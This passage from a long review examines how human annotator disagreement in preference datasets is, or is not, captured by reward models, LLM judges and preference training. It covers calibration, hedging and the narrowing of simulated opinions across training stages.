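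These labels show much more precisely how people split over open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time," but not whether they split less over settled questions. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the original requests and found 8,817 that called for a single answer, but all 50 annotated prompts came from the open-ended group. Testing whether votes differ between matters of taste and matters of fact would require asking equally large panels about both kinds of request.

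### Answers made up on the spot

Drawing on six decades of survey research, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotators may have no preference to report. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave very different answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

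Constructed preferences are a less extreme case. People weigh real considerations, but only when asked, and their answer depends on what comes to mind at that moment. For example, people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than when told of a "10% mortality rate". Annotators may also understand the criterion differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, they are answering different questions, and each may do so consistently.

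Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. The dataset covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were.

PRISM contained 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or carelessness, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One participant saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that the answer could look balanced at one time and evasive at another.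 If so, the same person's ratings may both reward and penalise a model for not taking sides.

The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended partly on the type of content, so it is partly by design that all the inconsistent ratings of greetings count as non-attitudes. The paper also gives two very different overall rates of inconsistent ratings for PRISM. The main text reports 136 of 683 comparable pairs (20%), while an appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%).

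PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of similar prompts. They judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent requests in different words. For these pairs, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers also report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. The abstract and results both give this figure, but an appendix makes it unclear which prompts it counts. For each prompt, the team repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 prompts changed verdict when the team drew only from the more consistent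 half, and 11 did when it drew only from the less consistent half. The appendix doesn't give the total number of prompts. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and the combined count of 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. The percentage may therefore include prompts that flipped when the team kept only the less consistent annotators.

This test measures inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who considers one question about privacy harmless and another dangerous can therefore score as inconsistent without contradicting themselves. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the verdicts stricter. The result shows that majority labels can depend heavily on whose votes are counted, but it is weaker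 evidence that the removed votes were meaningless.

It is unclear how far this applies to MultiPref or HelpSteer2. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than rating something abstract, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They say that most widely used preference datasets can't reveal non-attitudes because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Asking annotators again a week later would help distinguish firm, opposite tastes from random choices, since people with firm tastes should mostly repeat their answers.

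### Split votes and contested questions

An annotator may firmly prefer one response for reasons unrelated to the user's question. Neither response in the necklace pair ranked gold above silver, so the split vote doesn't show how many people prefer each metal. Annotators can also disagree about responses to a settled question if one wants the single word "Nouakchott" and another wants a paragraph about the city. And they can all prefer the same response to a highly contested question, for instance because the other response is full of typing errors.

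*Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data (such as ambiguous text), the task (such as a poorly designed interface) and the annotators (including their backgrounds, preferences and errors). These sources can interact, and votes alone don't show which of them caused a split.

Crowdworkers may also know too little about a subject for their votes to show how much informed people disagree. Recruiting experts would help, but they wouldn't necessarily agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who assessed AI responses about mental health disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and averaging their scores can't resolve that difference. A split among such experts is better evidence than a split among crowdworkers that a question is contested, provided that the experts disagree about the advice and not about its length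 or tone.

Training a model to hedge wherever annotators disagree could therefore teach it false balance. The model might hedge about Mauritania's capital because annotators disagreed about how long the answer should be, yet state as fact that gold is better because they all preferred the tidier of two responses.

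## Whether reward models and LLM judges can tell a split from a consensus

Split votes are an imperfect sign that a question is contested, but they are the only record of disagreement that most reward models learn from. A Bradley-Terry model can represent that disagreement only by giving the two responses closer scores, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models give closer scores to responses that split annotators.

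### Score gaps on agreed, tied and split pairs

They trained small reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, starting from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and held out some pairs for testing. They trained half of these models on one aggregated label per pair and half on every annotator's vote. Most were Bradley-Terry models, but for HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which predict the helpfulness rating itself. They tested two larger public reward models, Skywork 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 70B, only on MultiPref because both had already been trained on HelpSteer2.

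The test pairs fell into three groups. In agreed preferences, no annotator rejected the majority's choice. In agreed ties, most annotators called the responses equal. The third group, diverging preferences, included a subset in which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

For the regression model trained on aggregated labels, the score gap averaged 1.57 points on agreed preferences, 0.86 on agreed ties, 1.22 on diverging preferences and 1.34 on the strongest splits. So the gap where annotators took strongly opposite sides was still 85% as wide as where they agreed on a preference.

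Training on every vote narrowed the gaps on agreed pairs as well as split ones, when it should have mainly affected the split pairs. The regression model's gap fell from 1.57 to 0.68 on agreed preferences and from 0.86 to 0.34 on ties. For MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model's average confidence in the response it favoured fell from 79% to 67% on agreed preferences, which is, if anything, too low for pairs on which no annotator dissented. Zhang and colleagues describe reward models as decisive about divisive pairs, but these small models were not very decisive about any pairs. Their main fault was that they were about as confident when annotators split as when annotators agreed.

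### The gap as a detector of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also treated a narrow gap as a prediction that annotators would split. They graded these predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that divided annotators has a narrower gap than a randomly chosen pair that didn't. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

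Percentages in the table are the average probability a reward model gave to the response it favoured, and the other gaps are differences in score.

| Reward model | Test data | Gap, agreed preferences | Gap, agreed ties | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | MultiPref | 79% | 66% | 0.458 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | MultiPref | 67% | 58% | 0.438 |
| Skywork 27B | MultiPref | 84% | 76% | 0.494 |
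| Nemotron 70B | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | 0.400 |
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | HelpSteer2 | 75% | 67% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | HelpSteer2 | 72% | 63% | 0.489 |
| Regression, aggregated labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all votes | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.481 |

None of the eight did better than guessing. For Nemotron, the divided pair had the wider gap about 60% of the time.

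These figures may understate how well the reward models tell divided pairs from undivided ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the undivided pairs only as "high-agreement preferences", so it is unclear whether they include agreed ties. Ties have the narrowest gaps, so a detector that looks for narrow gaps would wrongly flag them first. For example, if a detector had an AUROC of 0.55 against clear preferences and 0.35 against ties, and a third of the undivided pairs were ties, its overall AUROC would be 0.48.

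The regression model's averages suggest that the AUROC calculation included ties. The model's average gap was wider on agreed preferences (1.57) than on the strongest splits (1.34), so an AUROC comparing only those two groups would probably exceed 0.5, but the reported figure is 0.488. This is only an inference, because averages don't determine how individual pairs rank. Still, it fits the weaker conclusion that the model responds slightly to splits rather than not at all, with a split narrowing the gap a little and a tie narrowing it much more.

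No detector could reach an AUROC of 1 on this test, because a panel of four often misrepresents how divided people are. Suppose that 90% of people would choose the same response in half the pairs, and 60% would in the other half. Ignoring ties, panels of four would be unanimous on 66% of the first kind and 16% of the second. A reward model that knew the exact percentages would then get an AUROC of 0.76. The panels therefore explain part of the gap between the reward models' scores and 1, but in this example they would not explain a drop from 0.76 to below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' reward models that predict a spread of scores, described in a later section, did better than guessing on the same test.

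### LLM judges name winners in split pairs

Developers also use LLM judges, language models prompted to compare or score responses in place of a person. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the same groups of pairs, with a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 73.1% | 64.6% |
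| Agreed ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongest splits | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. It called ties on more than half of the pairs that annotators had called ties, so a general reluctance to call ties doesn't explain this. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat more likely overall to call a tie when annotators disagreed, but not when they disagreed most strongly.

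The judge and the reward models may both be responding to how much two responses differ. Two similar answers get similar scores, and people rate them as equal. A 53-word answer and a 356-word answer about necklaces differ greatly, so a scorer has more to reward and people have more to disagree about.

If three of four annotators prefer one response, a judge that names it the winner may be right about the majority. The verdict misleads only if someone takes it as a sign of consensus or trains a model on it as if the annotators had agreed.

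On prompts that could mean several things, the judge also gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to responses that asked the user to clarify. In WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, Zhang and colleagues found six cases with a response that asked for clarification, and that response lost in five of them. The higher score for covering several interpretations is some evidence that judges don't always reward one-sided answers. But the comparison omits responses that assumed one interpretation without saying so, which would be the nearest equivalent of "Gold is better".

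### Different scores for equally good answers

A scorer can also give very different scores to equally correct answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Several names are correct, since the tournament has singles and doubles titles. An early Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won neither, got −18.8, a higher score than Farah's. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 18-point gap between the two correct answers implies that people would choose Djokovic about 66 million times for every time they chose Farah.

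Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures to replace accuracy. *Discriminative ability* is the chance that a better response outscores a worse one by more than a set tolerance. *Specificity* is the chance that two equally good responses score within that tolerance of each other. On the Wimbledon prompt, with a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model scored 83.3% on discriminative ability but only 25% on specificity.

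They also prove that a reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still have poor specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, and the reward model adds a bonus or penalty of up to half a step for an irrelevant feature such as style. A better response always outscores a worse one, so the model gets a perfect score on any benchmark that only checks the order. But two equally good responses almost never get the same score.

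Treating small gaps as ties helps, at a price. If the irrelevant part varies evenly over its range and the tolerance is ε steps, then

> specificity = ε(2 − ε)
>
> discriminative ability between neighbouring steps = 1 − ε²/2

A wider tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability. Their average is highest, at about 83%, when the tolerance is two-thirds of a step, which gives 89% specificity and 78% discriminative ability. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore propose sorting scores into a few levels instead, and report that training with these levels produced better models.

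Benchmarks rarely penalise models for mistaking a split for a consensus. RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, has a subset for ties, but that subset makes up only one-sixteenth of the average score.

Equal scores would be appropriate for Djokovic and Farah. For necklaces, they would at least stop training from favouring one metal over the other, but they would not show that 60% of people prefer gold, because Viswanathan and colleagues treat preferences among equally good responses as artefacts of the rating process rather than something the reward model should learn.

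### Lower correlations where annotators disagree

Infinity-Chat has 25 human ratings for each response to an open-ended request, so it can be used to test whether automated scores match human ratings when annotators disagree. Jiang and colleagues scored 750 responses with six leading reward models, four LLM judges and 56 language models. For the language models, the score was how predictable the response was to the model. They correlated these scores with the average human rating, first across all the responses and then across only those that divided annotators most. The correlations were substantially lower for the divisive responses. They also dropped among responses of similar quality, and in a parallel test on pairs of responses.

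Some of this drop would occur even if the scorers were equally good everywhere. A correlation depends on how widely the things being compared vary. Height predicts success at basketball quite well among all adults but poorly among professional players, who are nearly all tall. The standard correction for this effect is

> r in the subset = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the full set and u is the spread (standard deviation) of human averages in the subset, as a fraction of their spread in the full set. The formula assumes that scores rise in a straight line with human averages and scatter equally around it.

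Jiang and colleagues chose the similar-quality responses by removing those with unusually high or low ratings. If average ratings follow a bell curve, their strictest filter removes everything more than 1.35 standard deviations from the mean and leaves 69% of the original spread. A correlation of 0.5 would then drop to 0.37, even though the scorer is no worse.

Choosing responses by disagreement also narrows the range of average ratings, though less directly. Jiang and colleagues ranked responses by entropy, which is highest when ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 and so average 3. A response that averages 4.5 must have mostly 4s and 5s, so it can't be among the most divisive. The most divisive responses therefore tend to average near 3. If this halved the spread of averages, a correlation of 0.5 would drop to roughly 0.28. If it left only a quarter of the spread, the correlation would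 drop to 0.14.

Disagreement also makes the average ratings less reliable. When ratings spread evenly over the scale, the average of 25 ratings typically misses the true average by about 0.28 points. If the true averages in a subset varied by only 0.3 points, even a perfect scorer would have a correlation of about 0.73 with the measured averages. The smallest subset, the most divisive 2%, contains only 15 responses, too few to measure a correlation precisely.

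How much of the reported drop remains after accounting for these effects depends on how widely the average human ratings vary within each subset. Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they chose the subsets in other ways, but the problem remains because any group of similar-quality responses has a narrow range of average ratings. A better test would compare a set of divisive responses with a set of uncontroversial ones whose averages vary equally. Even that test would measure only how well scorers track the average rating, which a scorer could do perfectly without detecting that half the annotators loved a response and half hated it.

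### Taste with the errors removed

Other tests measure whether reward models can recognise quality when no response is wrong. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce one such test, WritingPreferenceBench, with 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts, from poems to advertising copy. The team removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators then rated the texts from 0 to 3 for creativity and style, and the team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

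Four standard reward models, which output a score directly, chose the better text 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Ying and colleagues contrast this with 95% on the original RewardBench, which tests mostly safety, factual errors and following instructions. They conclude that reward models learn mainly to detect errors.

Scores varied around the average. RM-Mistral-7B got 62.6% on the English pairs, far more than luck would explain with 1,200 pairs. Two other models have almost identical English results in every genre, which suggests a copying error in the results table. Without those two entries, the average would be 54.7%, which wouldn't change the conclusion much.

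Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, but their scores varied widely. The headline figure of 81.8% is one model's result in English, and the same model scored 73.3% in Chinese. Two others ranged from 50.3% to 62.6%, and the average over all three models and both languages was 64.6%. Reasoning did not help general-purpose LLM judges. The 14 judges averaged 53.9%, and OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese. The best reasoning reward model's result may be due more to its training than to its reasoning.

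This benchmark tests the opposite ability to the one Zhang and colleagues tested. It includes only texts on which annotators mostly agreed, so it measures whether reward models recognise a shared taste, such as the preference of Hume's critics for Milton over Ogilby. A low score doesn't show how confident the reward models were, because accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the scores they give two texts. If the gaps were narrow, the models would be treating the texts as nearly tied. Wide gaps in random directions would be more harmful, because training would then enforce tastes that nobody held.

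Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) used a broader set of subjective requests in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*. They collected 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, and kept only creative or everyday requests that didn't need technical accuracy. In a sample of 50, two independent annotators found both answers acceptable over 92% of the time, although users had named a winner in 78.8% of the full set.

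Seven reward models' scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on these votes, which the paper reports as DailyBench results. Large improvements on questions with better and worse answers came with only small improvements on subjective ones.

But 69% may be close to the best possible result. Each label is one user's vote, so if every comparison split users 70/30, a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would match 70% of the votes. Jia and colleagues infer a split of about 70/30, and they note that agreement between human annotators is only 70% to 80%. A low score could therefore mean that the reward model is poor or that people disagree, and accuracy alone can't show which.

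They also found that judges can recognise the case for either answer when told what to look for. GPT-4o first wrote possible reasons to prefer each answer, such as conciseness or depth. Given the reasons for the user's chosen answer, GPT-4.1 picked that answer 95.7% of the time in one test set. Given the reasons for the rejected answer, it picked the rejected one 89.3% of the time. The task was fairly easy because GPT-4o had seen both answers when it wrote the reasons. Even so, the difference suggests that the judge leaned towards the popular choice when its instructions favoured the other answer.

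### Rewards for vague answers

Reward models and LLM judges can favour vague answers, whereas a consistent preference for definite ones would encourage false confidence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions, mostly about language-technology research, into vague and specific versions. Four reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, and their choices conflicted with the human majority in more than half the cases. LLM judges also favoured vague answers more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalise vague claims less because they are harder to prove false.

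Three of the researchers gave the human verdicts because the questions needed expertise. The measure counts a human tie as a vote against the vague version, so a reward model that picks the vague version of a tied pair is always counted as conflicting with the human verdict. Some of the mismatch may come from that rule.

Vagueness in this study means making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. One example is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health", which contains no hedge. Rewarding such answers could lead a model to list six factors to consider when buying a necklace, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the model to add that opinions differ, and it would be even less likely to teach it to say so about a settled fact, such as the name of a capital city. The bias is therefore weak evidence for false balance, though it does count against the simple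 view that reward models prefer the most definite answer. The next section describes a more direct test, with hedged answers.

### From scores to training

If a reward model scores two responses almost as far apart when people split 60/40 as when they agree unanimously, training pushes almost as hard toward the preferred response in both cases. The penalty for drifting from the starting model can't correct this, because it rescales every gap in scores by the same factor.

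Some training methods would lose the distinction between a split and a consensus even if the reward scores captured it perfectly. Viswanathan and colleagues note that many algorithms compare each response's reward with the batch average. GRPO, a popular one, compares responses to the same prompt and, in its original form, also divides by the spread of their rewards. Two responses that score 0.1 above and below the average then influence training as much as two that score 3 above and below it, so a narrow gap on a matter of taste becomes as strong a signal as a wide gap on a matter of fact.

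What the model learns still depends on which response scores higher. A reward model that didn't detect splits over style might train it to give everyone the same length or layout. None of the tests compared an unqualified answer to a question of taste with one that mentioned disagreement. A reward model could fail to detect that people would split over the length of an answer about necklaces, and still score "It depends on what she wears" well above "Gold is better".

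## Models compared before and after preference training

A reward model's scores show which way training pushes a language model, but not how much the model changes. Comparing the same model before and after training measures that change, so it comes closest to showing cause and effect. Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. They first produce a base model, which continues text, and then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate example answers. Preference training usually comes after that. Many studies compare only the base model with the finished one, so they can't show which later stage caused a change.

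### Hedges and emphasis in GPT-3 and Llama 2

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, at three stages: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. For Llama 2, they had only the base and finished versions. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and in most prompts also asked for an expression of certainty.

The base versions and the supervised version of GPT-3 produced more hedges than emphatic phrases, and the switch to more emphatic phrases appeared at the last stage, in the RLHF versions. Of nine deployed models, six used significantly more emphatic phrases than hedges, but two of the smaller ones, Llama-2-7B and Claude Instant, leaned toward hedges.

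To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues tested a public OpenAssistant reward model. They paired questions like "What is the capital of X?" with phrases such as "I think it's". Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged phrases implies that people would choose the plain one over the hedged one by about 360 to 1.

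The data behind this reward model show a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so annotators did not generally favor expressions of certainty. In direct comparisons, they preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, or odds of no more than about 1.2 to 1. Part of the difference may be due to the narrow test. The datasets cover many subjects, but the test asked about a capital, and a bare "Perhaps it's" is a poor reply to that question.

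That narrowness also limits what the scores show. A hedge is usually a fault in an answer to a settled question, so even a reward model that distinguished perfectly between settled and contested questions would give "Perhaps it's Nouakchott" a low score. Zhou and colleagues don't report separate hedging rates for contested questions in the preference data, so annotators could, as in the earlier toy case, dislike hedges overall and still prefer them in answers about necklaces.

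The comparison supports the conclusion that RLHF made these models sound surer about questions of fact. They sounded too sure, since only 53% of the emphatic answers across the deployed models were correct. The comparison doesn't show that RLHF made the models conceal disagreement about taste.

### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found more direct evidence that an answer's appeal affects judgments of fact, which the high correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 doesn't show. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, a second rated overall quality and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample of the responses for errors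 themselves.

Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the text was assertive. They marked more errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the researchers themselves found fewer in the cautious responses, apparently because those were shorter and made fewer claims.

In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators responses that a model had written for a different prompt. They told the annotators to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the annotators still marked these misplaced responses as less accurate. Apparently, a bad impression of the responses affected their judgment of the facts. This is stronger evidence than the correlation that preference data combine two kinds of judgment, because it shows that a reaction to tone or relevance can affect even a separate rating for factual accuracy.

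Training on such ratings could make models more assertive, but the paper's evidence for this is weak. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is hard to determine. They also found that Meta's Llama 2 13B, trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the two had different base models and their training details weren't comparable. One of the paper's tables labels Command "No RLHF", but Cohere had tuned it on preference scores, so both models had some preference training.

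An assertive model can also be very cautious. When asked how to make sloe gin, Command gave a recipe. Llama 2 warned that making it at home might be illegal in some places and that some recipes might contain harmful ingredients, and it gave a recipe only when told to be authoritative.

### Calibration on questions of fact

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a well-known early comparison. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%, though scores on individual exams moved by up to 12 points. Later papers cite the report as evidence that training after the base stage made the model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy.

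*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer open models. It used four-option MMLU questions and took the probability the model gave each option as its confidence. The main measure, expected calibration error, groups these probabilities into ten bands. If options with a probability of around 90% are correct 70% of the time, that band has an error of 20 points. The overall error is the average across bands, weighted by the number of cases in each.

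They also tested each finished model with and without the chat format, which labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's. The table gives calibration error in percentage points.

| Model | Base | Finished, no chat format | Finished, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
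| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The error rose by 15.8 points on average, of which the chat format accounted for 2.7. Accuracy also rose, by about 5 points. The increase in error ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma, so the training recipe or the base model must matter a lot.

Users see only the model's words, not these internal probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated when it stated its confidence as a number than its internal probabilities suggested. But when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in words or percentages, the finished models were still worse calibrated than the base models. Their demanding test asked about each of four options separately, and the models' confidence in these mutually exclusive answers added up to far more than 100%. The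 finished models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it came from the user.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training, since the finished models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also leave open whether the same overconfidence occurs on subjective tasks.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered study of 11 deployed models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions but underconfident on easy ones.

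One of the tests varied difficulty while keeping the subject the same. The models received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. Actuarial tables supplied the true chance. For a guess within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. For a guess within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence rose as the task became easier, but by less than the true chance did. The models marketed for reasoning had an average calibration error of 3.7 points on this test, compared with 15.0 for the others.

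Michael and colleagues tested no base models, so their results don't show where the fault came from. But they do show how one fault can cause two opposite errors. A model whose wording varied too little with how contested a question is would show false confidence about necklaces and false balance about capitals.

### The spread of simulated opinions

Surveys record how people's answers split, so researchers can test whether training moves a model towards that split or away from it. The results from 2023 were mixed. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) found that models tuned on human feedback were less likely than other models to choose a survey's option to refuse to answer. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) summarises work from the same period as finding that models' answers are usually concentrated on a few options much more than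 people's are. But on questions from a US census survey, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that tuned models' answers were still generally more spread out than people's, and that the amount of spread varied more from question to question than it did for base models.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It combines 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to personality tests. Models had to predict what share of a group of people would choose each option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than spreading the answers evenly scores 0.

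Across 13 pairs of base and finished models, further training raised scores most, by up to 40 points, on questions where people agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement increased, and scores fell on the most divided questions. The correlation between human disagreement and the benefit of training was −0.942, though the analysis averaged results within groups of questions, which makes any trend look tidier. Hu and colleagues estimate that training raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably through better instruction-following, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the models' predictions.

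This pattern could come from the hypothesised error or from models that can't detect disagreement at all. Suppose people split 95/5 on one question and 55/45 on another. A base model predicts 50/50 for both, and the finished model predicts 80/20 for both. Training reduces the error on the first question from 45 points to 15 and increases it on the second from 5 points to 25. It appears to improve predictions where people agree and worsen them where people disagree, although neither model distinguishes the two questions.

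The base models in *SimBench* were probably close to this. The best of them scored only 15.9, so their predictions were little better than an even spread, which is nearly right whenever people are evenly divided. The researchers read the base models' answers from internal probabilities but asked the finished models to state percentages, because they had found that this worked better for finished models. The comparison therefore uses the best method for each kind of model, but training isn't the only difference between them.

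### Which stage narrows the answers

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one model through every stage of training. The model, Tulu 3, is an open model that started as Llama 3.1 70B and was trained in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The third used verifiable rewards, meaning automatic checks of correctness.

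Each version answered six questions from the World Values Survey in the role of real respondents from 12 countries. A prompt of about 60 words described each respondent, for instance as a 68-year-old Australian Catholic man with traditional views. Ziaei compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the respondents' answers, and a value of 1 means the two are equal. The distance in the table is roughly how many points on the answer scale the model's answers would have to shift to match the respondents'.

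| Version | Spread relative to people | Distance from people's answers | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 0.52 | 50.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.59 | 0.71 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 0.69 | 49.7% |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.60 | 0.69 | 50.6% |

The spread halved during supervised fine-tuning, before the model was trained on any preference data, and the preference stage restored a little of it. Preference training therefore didn't cause the narrowing, at least in this model family. Anyone who compared only the first and last versions could easily have concluded that it did.

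Training on preferences can still narrow the range of answers if the data favor that. Ziaei also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on the survey responses themselves. DPO reduced the spread of its answers by 0.11 and supervised fine-tuning by 0.05, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Reinforcement learning reduced the spread far more, from 0.73 to 0.21. The reward for an answer was higher the more often people in that country had given it, so the best strategy was to give the most common answer every time.

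A narrow spread of answers isn't always an error in a chatbot. One survey question asked respondents to rate, from 1 (never) to 10, how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife. GPT-4o answered 1 for every respondent, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Its answers misrepresent Kenyan opinion, but few people would want a chatbot to treat the question as a matter of taste when a user asks it directly.

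*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured narrowing by asking the base and finished versions of Qwen3-14B each of 200 questions ten times. It grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent words. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average and the finished model's into 3.58. But this method can count two phrasings of the same answer as different. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, where ten identical correct answers would be ideal.

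*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model gave the same answer all 50 times in 57 of 100 pairings of an opinion question with a described person. As the title indicates, a tuned model may be able to describe a split in opinion that its own answers don't reproduce. Information about the split may therefore survive training without appearing in the model's answers.

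### Predicting how annotators divide

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict disagreement, rather than inferring it from repeated answers. The five datasets covered three tasks: identifying hate speech, recognising emotions in online posts and choosing the better of two chatbot responses. For each item, the model estimated the percentage of annotators who would give a certain label.

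The study compared RLHF models with DeepSeek-R1 models, which represent training on verifiable rewards, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. If training on correctness and taste together makes a model less accurate about disagreement, one might expect training on correctness alone to do less harm.

The results don't support that expectation. On items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the verifiable-reward models came closer to the true percentage in only 18% of 50 matched settings. On randomly chosen items, they came closer in 62% of settings but were better at ranking items by disagreement in only 40%.

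RLHF models generally did better when the prompt told them to reason step by step, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem. Without worked examples in the prompt, the verifiable-reward models did worse on the most divisive items in all five datasets than RLHF models that reasoned first. In four of the five, they did better than RLHF models that answered immediately.

Neither kind of model did well on those items. Averaged over sizes, their estimates missed by 19 to 29 points. A constant guess of 50% would have missed by at most 17, because the researchers had selected items on which the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators. The models had no information about this selection, and the same guess would do badly where people agree. Still, the size of the errors shows that the models often predicted fairly strong agreement where annotators were divided, or predicted the wrong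 majority.

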